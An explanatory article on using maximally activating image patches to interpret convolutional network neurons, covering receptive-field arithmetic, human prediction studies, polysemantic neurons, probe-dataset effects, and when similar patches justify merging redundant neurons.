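# Using maximally activating patches to diagnose redundancy and spurious correlations in trained convolutional networks

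## What are maximally activating patches, and how are they collected?

A maximally activating patch is a piece of an image that activates one neuron of a trained image network more strongly than almost any other piece in a large collection of images. Researchers collect these patches to get an idea of what the neuron responds to, and usually display about ten of them side by side. The networks studied this way are mostly convolutional neural networks.

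### The parts of a convolutional network

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, for example 5 pixels high, 5 wide and 3 colours deep. The network lays this block over one spot of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the block by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A function called ReLU, max(0, x), turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting grid of values, one per position, is the filter's activation map.

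A layer holds many filters and so produces a stack of maps. Each map in the stack is a channel. Filters in the next layer run through all the channels below them, much as the first filters run through the three colours. Leaving out the bias, the value of channel o at position (i, j) is

a(i, j, o) = max(0, Σ θ(h, w, u, o) · f(s·i + h, s·j + w, u))

where f is the stack of maps from the layer below, θ holds the filter's weights, s is the stride, and the sum runs over the filter's height h, its width w and the channels u below. Between convolutions many networks insert pooling layers, which shrink the maps. Max-pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest value in each small window.

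"Neuron" here means a whole channel, since a single filter produces every value in it. Other writers often call each position in each channel a separate unit.

After the last convolution, the network condenses its maps into one list of numbers for the whole image, the feature vector of the penultimate layer. Each entry in this vector also counts as a neuron. Older networks compute the vector with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, while many later ones average each channel over all its positions. For each class, the final layer then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, called the class's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

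### From activation map to crops

Krishna (2025), in *Lecture 8*, of a course at the University of Washington, teaches the collection of patches in three short instructions, with a layer of 128 channels, each a 13×13 map, as the example. Spelled out, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and a channel, say channel 17 of the 128.
2. Run a probe dataset through the network with its weights frozen.
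3. For each image, find the highest of the 169 values in the channel's map, and record the value and its position.
4. Rank the images by this value and keep the top k.
5. Trace each peak back to its receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence that one value.
6. Crop the region out of each image and display the crops in a grid.

One pass over the images is enough for every neuron in the network, because the network computes all its maps anyway.

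The fifth step needs some arithmetic. Call the filter width of layer l k_l and its stride s_l. Let r_l be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and j_l the distance in pixels between the fields of two neighbouring positions. At the image itself both r_0 and j_0 equal 1. Going up the network,

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

The first line holds because a filter k positions wide covers one field of the layer below plus k − 1 more, each shifted j pixels from the one before. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) derives it this way and applies it across eleven layers of a pose-estimation network, where the field grows from 9 pixels to 400.

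A smaller network is easier to check by hand. Take a 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution, none of them with padding (extra zeros around the border):

| Layer | Width k | Stride s | Field r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2×2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose a neuron in the last layer peaks at row 5, column 7, counting from zero. Row 5 depends on rows 5–7 of the pooled map, which depend on rows 10–15 of the first activation map, which in turn depend on pixel rows 10–17. Similarly, column 7 depends on pixel columns 14–21. The crop is therefore an 8×8 square with its top left corner at pixel (10, 14).

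With padding, part of a unit's receptive field can lie outside the image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows that positions u to v in one layer depend on positions s·u − p to s·v − p + k − 1 in the layer below, where s is the stride, p is the left padding and k is the kernel size. In the version of AlexNet analysed there, the receptive field at the top layer is 195 pixels wide, and the first position's field starts 64 pixels outside the image, so only 131 columns of that crop contain image pixels.

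They give the width of the receptive field at the top layer as 212 pixels in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, both standard architectures. A typical input is 224 pixels wide, so cropping to the receptive field removes nothing in the last layers of ResNet-50, which is a more serious difficulty.

Pixels inside a field also differ greatly in their influence, because a central pixel can reach the neuron along many more paths than a corner pixel can. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in simplified networks the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. For n layers of equal-weight filters of width k and stride 1, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a field 41 pixels wide, and by this formula nearly all the influence along either axis comes from the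 middle 15 or so. Trained networks follow the formula less closely, since the influential area tends to grow during training, but a neuron named after an object at the edge of its crops may well be misnamed. Luo and colleagues call the influential middle the "effective receptive field", a phrase that Le and Borji use for the whole region.

### Early uses

By 2013 several groups were publishing pictures of this kind. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) described the method most plainly in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They used a single unit as though it were an object detector. They took about 10 million held-out region proposals, which are rectangles that a separate algorithm picks out as likely to contain an object, and sorted them by the unit's activation. They then discarded rectangles that overlapped a higher-scoring one and displayed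 the top 16. Some of the units they showed matched a recognisable category such as people or text, and one detected red blobs. They did not average the patches, because an average would have hidden the fact that some units respond to several kinds of thing. One unit they showed responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the top nine patches for each neuron, taken from ImageNet's validation images, beside projections of the structure in each patch that produced the activation. To make a projection, they set every activation in the layer to zero except the peak and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. The projections sometimes changed the interpretation of the patches. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common,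 but the projections showed the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus checked a few projections by sliding a grey square over test images, and found that the neuron's activity dropped when the square covered the structure in the projection.

They also changed AlexNet based on what they saw. Pictures of its first two layers showed filters with little coverage of the middle frequencies, and artefacts from the large stride. They cut the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2, and classification improved. People have therefore altered networks based on pictures of their neurons for about as long as such pictures have existed, although the evidence here was the filters and projections rather than the patches.

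The reverse projection relied on a record of which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without pooling, and the projection no longer gave recognisable images for its higher layers. They replaced it with guided backpropagation, which builds on a result from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). That paper showed that the reverse projection is the ordinary gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, except in how it treats ReLU. Guided backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only where both the incoming gradient and the ReLU's original input are positive. *Striving for Simplicity* shows the resulting images beside the top ten ImageNet patches for each filter, and Krishna's 2025 lecture still uses that figure to teach maximally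 activating patches.

### Choices that change the grid

Two people can follow the six steps on the same neuron and come back with different grids.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things may show only the more common one in its top nine patches. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) pass each neuron's top examples to CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and average the resulting vectors. On ImageNet, the average had settled by 30 examples. This supports keeping 30 examples for a computer to average, but it doesn't show whether a person needs 30 to recognise a second theme. Even 30 examples are a small fraction of what the neuron responds to and can give a misleading picture of the rest.

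We must also decide whether one image may supply several patches. Keeping only one peak per image, as in step 3, forces variety. Without that rule, patches from one photograph of a honeycomb could fill the whole grid for a neuron that responds to hexagons. Girshick and colleagues used a less strict rule that discards overlapping rectangles but allows separate regions of the same photograph.

The probe dataset can be held-out images or the training images. Held-out images show whether the neuron responds to the same thing in images the network wasn't trained on. Training images are better for finding spurious correlations in the training data, because a photographer's watermark that runs through one class there may be missing from a cleaner collection. Either way, the grid can only show patches from the dataset used. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron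 Concept Induction* (2026) warns that concept-based explanations can change with the probe dataset and with the list of available concepts.

The last choice is how to crop, which matters more now that networks have larger receptive fields. Dreyer and colleagues compute how much each part of the image contributed to the neuron's activation and cut away whatever scores below 1% of the maximum. Other recent work keeps the whole frame. *NeuronEye* (2026) masks the regions that do not activate the neuron, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) overlays a heat map that is redder where the activation is higher. These displays are easier to read than a ResNet-50 receptive-field crop that covers the whole image. But an attribution crop is subject to the attribution method's own errors, whereas a receptive-field crop always contains every pixel that could have affected the activation.

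### Searching for images and synthesising them

Activation maximisation answers the same question without a dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls the restriction to existing images needless and treats the task as an optimisation problem. With the network's weights frozen, find the input x that maximises the neuron's activation f(x), by repeating the step

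x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient ascent, the procedure that trains networks turned round so that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. In general it finds a local maximum only, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

Without further constraints, the procedure can also produce images unlike any photograph. The usual remedy is to maximise f(x) plus a second term that rewards natural-looking images. Krishna's lecture lists several ways to encourage such images, including penalising large pixel values and blurring the image every few steps. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and using image generators trained to produce natural-looking images. The chapter also compares the procedure to making adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier,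 because both increase an activation by changing the input.

A patch from a photograph of a dog may include fur, eyes, a lawn and perhaps its owner's hand, and the patch alone doesn't show which of them activated the neuron. A synthesised image contains only what the gradient (and the naturalness term) put there, but it may show a stimulus that the network will never receive in use. Dreyer and colleagues say they select examples from a dataset because synthetic ones often fall outside the range of the training data. Zeiler and Fergus objected that a single optimal image doesn't show how far the input can vary before the neuron stops responding. Patches are the more natural starting point for diagnosing what a network does with real photographs, and synthesis can help to separate things that always occur together in them.

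### Two diagnoses

People draw two conclusions about a network from its top patches. When many neurons have similar patches, they infer that the neurons duplicate one another and that many could be deleted with little loss of accuracy. When all of a neuron's patches come from one context, such as snow behind an animal, they infer that the network relies on a spurious correlation in its training data. Dreyer and colleagues have automated both kinds of analysis, with a measure of redundancy between neurons and a search for neurons tied to spurious features. But people who draw the first conclusion still assume that neurons with similar patches perform the same function, and that the network therefore has neurons it doesn't need. Those who draw the second assume that the classifier's decision depends on whatever excites the neuron. Patches are collected without examining the logits or changing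 the network, so each of these assumptions needs its own experiment.

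## How much of a neuron's behaviour do its top patches show?

Both diagnoses infer a neuron's behaviour from a handful of images, so they are unreliable if those images represent it poorly. Researchers have tested how well top images represent a neuron's behaviour by showing them to people and asking them to predict the neuron's response to new images. People do well when the new images come from the extremes of the neuron's range of responses, but much worse when the images are only slightly less extreme.

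### Can people predict a neuron's response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested neurons in the intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as Inception V1. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet's validation set or synthetic images made by activation maximisation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

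The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and people who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy dropped to 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. Showing more examples helped, and so did including weakly activating images, which the usual grid of top patches leaves out.

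Borowski and colleagues designed the task to find the best performance people could reach. One of the two new photographs came from the neuron's strongest activations and the other from its weakest, so 92% is an upper bound on how much people can learn about a neuron from its top images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same kind of task to more than 1,900 people online, using 767 neurons from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored about 80% with photographs whichever network the neurons came from, though there was some reason to expect the larger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons has less need to use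 one neuron for several purposes. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (a newer design not built around convolutions) than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the reference images the same but no longer took the two new photographs from the extremes of the neuron's activation range. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the neuron more than 99% of images did. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. They also could not tell from the easy task which neurons would stay predictable in the hard one.

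One could object that the harder task is unfair, because a neuron might respond to one thing at the top of its range and something else lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this and found that activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate bump at the top. They took this as a sign that the harder photographs belonged to the same regime as the reference images, so people should have been able to generalise. This seems too quick, since a smooth distribution can still contain different subjects at different activation levels. And if the neuron does respond to different subjects at lower activations, anyone who interprets it from its top patches will miss them.

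### Computed scores and human judgement

Human studies can't cover every neuron in a network, so Dreyer and colleagues used computed scores instead. To calculate their "clarity" score, they turn a neuron's top patches into vectors with a separate model, then average the similarity between pairs. They use similar scores to measure how alike two neurons' patches are and whether one neuron's patches have several themes.

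The computed scores correlated at above 0.74 with the judgements of more than 218 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In the similarity test, a participant saw three sets of ten patches, two from one neuron and one from another, and had to pick the odd set out. Participants picked correctly 85.6% of the time, while a rule that paired the two sets with the most similar vectors was right more than 97% of the time.

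Dreyer and colleagues calculated the correlation for similarity from only 59 of 108 sets of results. They dropped sets with less than 55% accuracy, which is a sensible way to remove people clicking at random. They also dropped sets in which a participant's confidence and similarity ratings didn't move in opposite directions, as they were expected to (the cut-off was a correlation of 0.15). The second rule favours people with orderly ratings, so the correlation across all participants was probably lower.

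The study supports using a computer to sort the patches of thousands of neurons. Participants never saw images outside the top 20 or had to predict a response to one, so the study doesn't support any conclusion about such images. A neuron can have very uniform top patches, and so a high clarity score, while its responses to other images are still hard to predict. This may explain why Dreyer and colleagues report large differences in interpretability between common networks while Zimmermann and colleagues found hardly any.

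### What lies below the top

Top patches show what is in the images that activate a neuron most, but they are not evidence that the neuron responds whenever the same content is present.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and bedrooms, contained neurons that detected objects. A neuron counted as a detector for an object if human raters judged that more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed that object.

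Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied an approximation of this test to AlexNet, using the images' class labels in place of raters. One unit in the first fully connected layer passed easily, since 59 of its top 60 images were monarch butterflies. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 monarch butterfly images, and the other 1,182 ranked below the top 60. They were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

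A lower threshold would include more of the butterflies, but also many more other images. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from the rest, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. Butterflies were only 1,241 of about 720,000 images, so even a fairly selective unit would produce more false alarms than hits. Still, this unit doesn't work as a butterfly detector at any threshold. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that monarch butterflies have more often than other things do.

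The same problem appeared in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. An automated method called Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's strong activations with objects outlined in labelled images, had picked out the best bus neuron in each of three versions of these networks. All three neurons responded more to buses than to other things on average, but none passed the 75% test.

How much does the rest of the range matter to the network's output? Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this by ablating every neuron in ResNet-50, one at a time, and running the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each neuron and each image x they calculated an impact,

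I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

where ΔAcc(x) is the accuracy that the neuron adds on this image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and ΔL(x) is the loss it adds, as a fraction of the total loss. (Loss is the penalty that a classifier incurs for giving the correct class a low probability.) They then ranked the images by activation, added up the absolute values of I(x) from the top, and divided by the sum over all images. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would carry 10% of the effect.

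| Top images included | Share of all images | Effect carried, first convolution | Effect carried, last group of layers | Effect carried, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

A neuron's top 15 images account for almost nine times their proportional share of its effect, and more than ten times in the last group of layers. But they are so few that they contribute only about 0.25% of the total. Over two thirds of the effect comes from images outside the top 10%.

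I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the average of the activation map, whereas top patches are usually ranked by its highest value, so the two methods can select different images. Their total also includes many changes in loss too small to affect any prediction.

Showing only a small share of a neuron's behaviour would also be harmless if the neuron responded to the same thing at every activation strength. This is roughly true of some neurons. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers responds to birds throughout most of its range, although the kind of bird changes with the strength of the activation. But neuron 136 in the same layers responds most strongly to snow, skis and snowmobiles, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals.

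### Polysemantic neurons

Neuron 136 looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Snow and dogs may not be entirely unrelated, though, since photographs of sled dogs contain both. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network with more features to represent than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. Dreyer and colleagues' scores fit this explanation, since the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic neurons than wider networks did.

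A small grid can hide a second theme in two ways. The simpler one is bad luck. Suppose that a second theme accounts for a share p of a neuron's strongest activations and that the two themes are mixed at random. The chance that none of the top k patches shows it is then

(1 − p)^k

A larger grid is less likely to miss a theme in the neuron's strongest activations. If a theme makes up a tenth of those activations and the patches are drawn from them at random, the chance that the grid contains no example of it is 39% with nine patches and 4% with thirty.

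Looking at more patches doesn't help much if a neuron's second theme activates it more weakly than the first. For neuron 136, going from nine patches to thirty would probably just show more snow. Someone who saw only those patches might delete the neuron as a duplicate of another snow neuron, or report it as evidence that the network relies on snowy backgrounds, without learning that it also responds to dogs.

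### A different probe dataset

The clearest demonstration that top examples depend on the probe dataset comes from BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the model's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Seen alone, each set would have seemed to show clearly what the neuron responds to.

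They labelled the top sentences of 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Both labellers saw a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions, against 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of sentences picked at random. I find this second result more worrying, because it means a set of top examples with a clear pattern isn't even good evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

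Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences at the far end differ between datasets. Image networks also give similar images similar vectors, so the same could happen in them, but we can't learn how often from an experiment on BERT.

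There is less direct evidence for vision. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that explain a network by matching its outputs to concepts labelled in a probe dataset. Different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same network. Top patches also depend on the probe dataset, but these methods do more than collect top patches, so the result may not carry over.

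Explanations based on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate, according to two 2023 studies that Oikarinen and Weng cite.

### Collecting better evidence

The cheapest improvement is to cluster the patches that one already has. Dreyer and colleagues split each neuron's top patches into two clusters and add up the vectors in each, giving totals v₁ and v₂. With two clusters, their polysemanticity score reduces to

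1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A score near zero means that the two clusters show much the same thing. The clustering always returns two groups, so it is the score that matters and not the fact that there are two. And of course it can't find a theme that never reached the top set.

To see the rest of a neuron's behaviour, we need patches from several bands of activation. Oikarinen and Weng divide the range between zero and a neuron's maximum into eight equal bands and plot which classes the images in each band belong to, which is how they found the dog images that activate neuron 136. We can also show a few patches from each band, which takes almost no extra work. The highest bands contain far fewer images than the lower ones, so it helps to write the number of images beside each row of patches.

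The lower bands are harder to describe. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, with the weights fitted to the whole range of activations. They test a description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on images not used in the fitting. A separate model estimates how likely each concept is to be in the image. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, predicted and real activations correlated at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods, all of which focus on the highest activations.

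A stricter test replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than giving the neuron its average value on every image. The new descriptions scored 0.07, and the earlier ones scored at most about 0.02. Covering the whole range therefore helps, but even these descriptions miss most of what the neuron contributes.

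Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For an image network, the second probe dataset should separate features that appear together in the first. If a neuron's ImageNet patches all show dogs in snow, a good second dataset would include many dogs indoors and many snowy scenes without dogs.

It also helps to run the search in reverse, as Gale and colleagues did, by collecting images of what the neuron supposedly detects and counting how many activate it. For the butterfly unit, this takes one pass over 1,241 images, 72 of which produce zero activation.

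## When do similar patches mean that two neurons do the same job?

Similar patches are weak evidence that two neurons do the same job. Two neurons can share all their top images and still respond differently to most other images. They can also respond to the same pattern, such as stripes, but push the network towards different classes. To decide whether a network needs both, we have to compare their activations over many images and check how the next layer uses them.

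Two neurons in the same layer can resemble each other in four ways. Their top patches may show similar content. Their activations may be correlated, meaning that their activation maps rise and fall together over many images. Their filters may hold nearly the same weights. Or they may be functionally redundant, so that the network can lose one of them with little change in its output, usually after an adjustment to the other's outgoing weights. People tend to see the first and infer the last, but the implications mostly run the other way:

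| What we know about neurons 1 and 2 | Are their top patches similar? | Are their activations correlated? | Can neuron 1 replace neuron 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same incoming weights and bias, up to a positive factor | Yes, identical | Yes, on any image | Yes |
| Proportional activations on the probe dataset | Yes, identical | Yes, on that dataset | Yes, on that dataset |
| Highly but not perfectly correlated activations | Often | Yes | Approximately |
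| Similar top patches | – | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| The network can do without neuron 2 | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

### Merging two neurons

Suppose that neuron 2 always outputs c times as much as neuron 1, with c above zero:

a₂ = c · a₁

A neuron in the next layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, v₁ and v₂, and adds the results. Substituting for a₂ gives

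v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ = v₁a₁ + v₂ca₁ = (v₁ + cv₂)a₁

We can therefore remove neuron 2 and change neuron 1's outgoing weight from v₁ to v₁ + cv₂, and the next layer will receive exactly the same sum.

Suppose neuron 2's output is c = 0.5 times neuron 1's, and their outgoing weights are v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 4. If neuron 1 outputs 3 for an image, neuron 2 outputs 1.5, and their weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 12. Merging neuron 2 into neuron 1 changes v₁ to 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and the sum is still 4 × 3 = 12. Ablating neuron 2 without changing v₁ reduces the sum to 6, which would make neuron 2 look important even though the network can do without it once v₁ is adjusted.

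In a convolutional network, a neuron's outgoing weights form a small grid for each filter in the next layer, and every entry in the grid changes in the same way. The condition a₂ = ca₁ has to hold at every position in the activation map, not only at the peaks that supply the top patches. Pooling between the layers preserves this relationship, because multiplying the values by c also multiplies their maximum or average by c. If the neurons also differ by a constant, the next layer's biases can compensate for it, except near the borders of the image, where padding replaces the constant with zeros.

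### Similar weights

*Online Filter Clustering and Pruning for Efficient ConvNets* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2019) derives the same kind of merge from the filters. If two filters have identical weights, they produce identical activation maps, so we can remove one after adding its outgoing weights to the other's. The paper leaves out the biases, which also have to match. If one filter is a positive multiple c of the other, the merge still works once we rescale the outgoing weights, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). It fails for a negative multiple because ReLU then sets one neuron to zero wherever the other is active.

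Two filters with identical weights give identical outputs on any image, but Zhou and colleagues note that filters in a trained network are never exactly equal, and that even similar ones are hard to find. Their method adds a penalty during training that pulls chosen pairs of filters together, so it creates duplicates to remove instead of looking for existing ones.

Two filters with nearly equal weights can still respond differently to the same input. If two filter vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, their difference is about 14% as long as either filter, since √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. Most inputs match a filter only loosely and produce a small activation, which a difference of this size can change by a large fraction.

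Two neurons can also have the same activations when their weights are dissimilar. Suppose that two channels in the layer below carry identical maps. If one neuron applies a small filter only to the first channel and another applies the same filter only to the second, their outputs are identical, but the cosine similarity of their weights is zero. Comparing activations would find this pair, which a search for similar filters would miss.

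### Correlated activations

Real neurons are rarely exactly proportional, so merging them in practice depends on how much error is tolerable. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *In situ TensorView*, give the merging argument for two activations that are only approximately equal. They look for candidates using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. In the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits, the filters they grouped together had correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. Merging such filters during training reduced the layer from 16 filters to 12.

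Their recipe is to add the two outgoing weights, which is correct if the activations are equal. However, the Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale. In the example above, the two neurons have a correlation of exactly 1, but adding their outgoing weights without the factor c would give (2 + 4) × 3 = 18 instead of 12. It is safer to estimate c from the data, for instance with the least-squares value

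c = Σa₁a₂ / Σa₁²

where the sums run over all images and positions. Chen and colleagues kept training their network after each merge, which may have corrected errors of this kind.

They also appear to calculate the correlations from activation maps summed over a batch of images. The sum of many handwritten digits is roughly a blur in the middle of the frame, so two filters' summed maps could correlate strongly even if the filters respond differently to individual digits. Calculating correlations over individual images and positions avoids this problem.

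If two neurons have a correlation of r, the best straight-line prediction of one from the other leaves 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, which is still 6% at 0.97 and 2% at 0.99. The typical error is then 24% or 14% of the predicted neuron's standard deviation. The next layer multiplies this error by v₂, so a mismatch that is trivial for one pair of neurons can be serious for another.

Judging similarity by pictures can also give a different result from judging it by correlation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one of their filters looks no more similar to the other two in its group than to a filter outside it. They advise users to trust the correlation, which is reasonable if the aim is to merge neurons, because the next layer depends on the neurons' activations and not on how similar they look to us.

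### Identical top images, different neurons

Consider two neurons, A and B, and the strength of their activation on ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Someone who compared their top three images would find the same images in the same order, with the same activations. But on images 4 to 9, whenever one neuron is active, the other is silent. Both have a mean of 4.2, and their correlation is

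Σ(A − 4.2)(B − 4.2) / Σ(A − 4.2)² = 17.6 / 125.6 ≈ 0.14

(The denominator is this simple only because A and B have the same variance.)

If we removed B and used A in its place with c = 1, the replacement would be wrong by 6 on six of the ten images, for a mean squared error of 21.6. The least-squares value, c = 0.64, reduces the error to 17.7. Replacing B with the constant 4.2 would reduce it further, to 12.6. A is therefore a worse substitute for B than a fixed number, even though the two neurons have the same top three images.

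A longer grid would have shown the difference, because A and B share only three of their top six images. In a real network, two neurons could have the same top images well past the end of any grid a person would look at, and differ only among the lower-ranked images that Oikarinen and Weng found account for most of a neuron's effect.

Two neurons can also do nearly the same job when their top patches differ. Suppose neuron C outputs 10 on images 1 to 3, 9 on images 4 to 6 and 0 on the rest, while neuron D outputs 9 on images 1 to 3, 10 on images 4 to 6 and 0 on the rest. They have no top-three images in common, but their correlation is 0.99, and replacing D's output with C's would never cause an error greater than 1.

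Some redundant neurons don't resemble any other single neuron. If neuron 3 always outputs the sum of the outputs of neurons 1 and 2, we can delete it and add its outgoing weights to theirs. If neurons 1 and 2 vary independently and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with neuron 3. A neuron can also be redundant because its outgoing weights are close to zero, whatever its patches look like. Searching for pairs of neurons with similar patches will therefore miss some redundant neurons.

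### Ways to measure similar patches

The simplest measure is the number of images that two top-k sets share, divided by k. For A and B it is 1 when k = 3 and 0.5 when k = 6. If two unrelated neurons each had 30 random images out of 50,000, they would share 0.018 images on average, so even a small overlap suggests some connection. But the connection may only be that two things often appear together in photographs. A ski neuron and a snow neuron can share many top images while responding to different parts of them, so it's worth comparing the crops as well.

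Overlap also misses neurons that respond to similar things in different photographs. Dreyer and colleagues can find these by comparing the average CLIP vectors of the neurons' cropped top images. If ϑₖ is the average vector of neuron k, its similarity to neuron j is the cosine between their vectors:

sim(k, j) = (ϑₖ · ϑⱼ) / (‖ϑₖ‖ ‖ϑⱼ‖)

The redundancy of a set of m neurons is then the average similarity between each neuron and its closest match:

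redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ max_{j≠k} sim(k, j)

For example, if three neurons have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the closest match is 0.9 for two of them and 0.4 for the third, so the redundancy is 0.73.

The formula uses only each neuron's closest match, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are surplus. A layer of 512 neurons scores 1 whether it consists of 256 identical pairs or 512 copies of one neuron. If these look-alikes were true duplicates, we could remove 256 neurons in the first case and 511 in the second.

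Averaging can also make different neurons look alike. A neuron with some patches of snow and some of dogs could have nearly the same average vector as a neuron that responds only to dogs in snow. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) avoids this by clustering each neuron's patches, with the number of clusters chosen automatically, and describing each cluster separately. *NeurFlow* (2025) also clusters each neuron's examples, then puts two neurons in the same group if any cluster of one matches any cluster of the other. This is a sensible way to find all the neurons involved in representing snow, but a bad way to choose neurons to delete, because it would group a neuron that responds to snow and dogs with one that responds only to snow.

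Other methods set a similarity threshold. *VisCUIT* (2022) trains a copy of the classifier to give similar vectors to patches from the same neuron and dissimilar vectors to patches from different neurons. A neuron joins an existing group if its patches still match that group's with an inner product above 0.9. This test is quite demanding because neurons are grouped only if training fails to separate their patches. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) instead groups neurons whose text descriptions have an average similarity of at least 0.8. Text is less directly tied to what the neurons compute, so two neurons described as "green field" will match even if one responds to the colour and the other to the texture.

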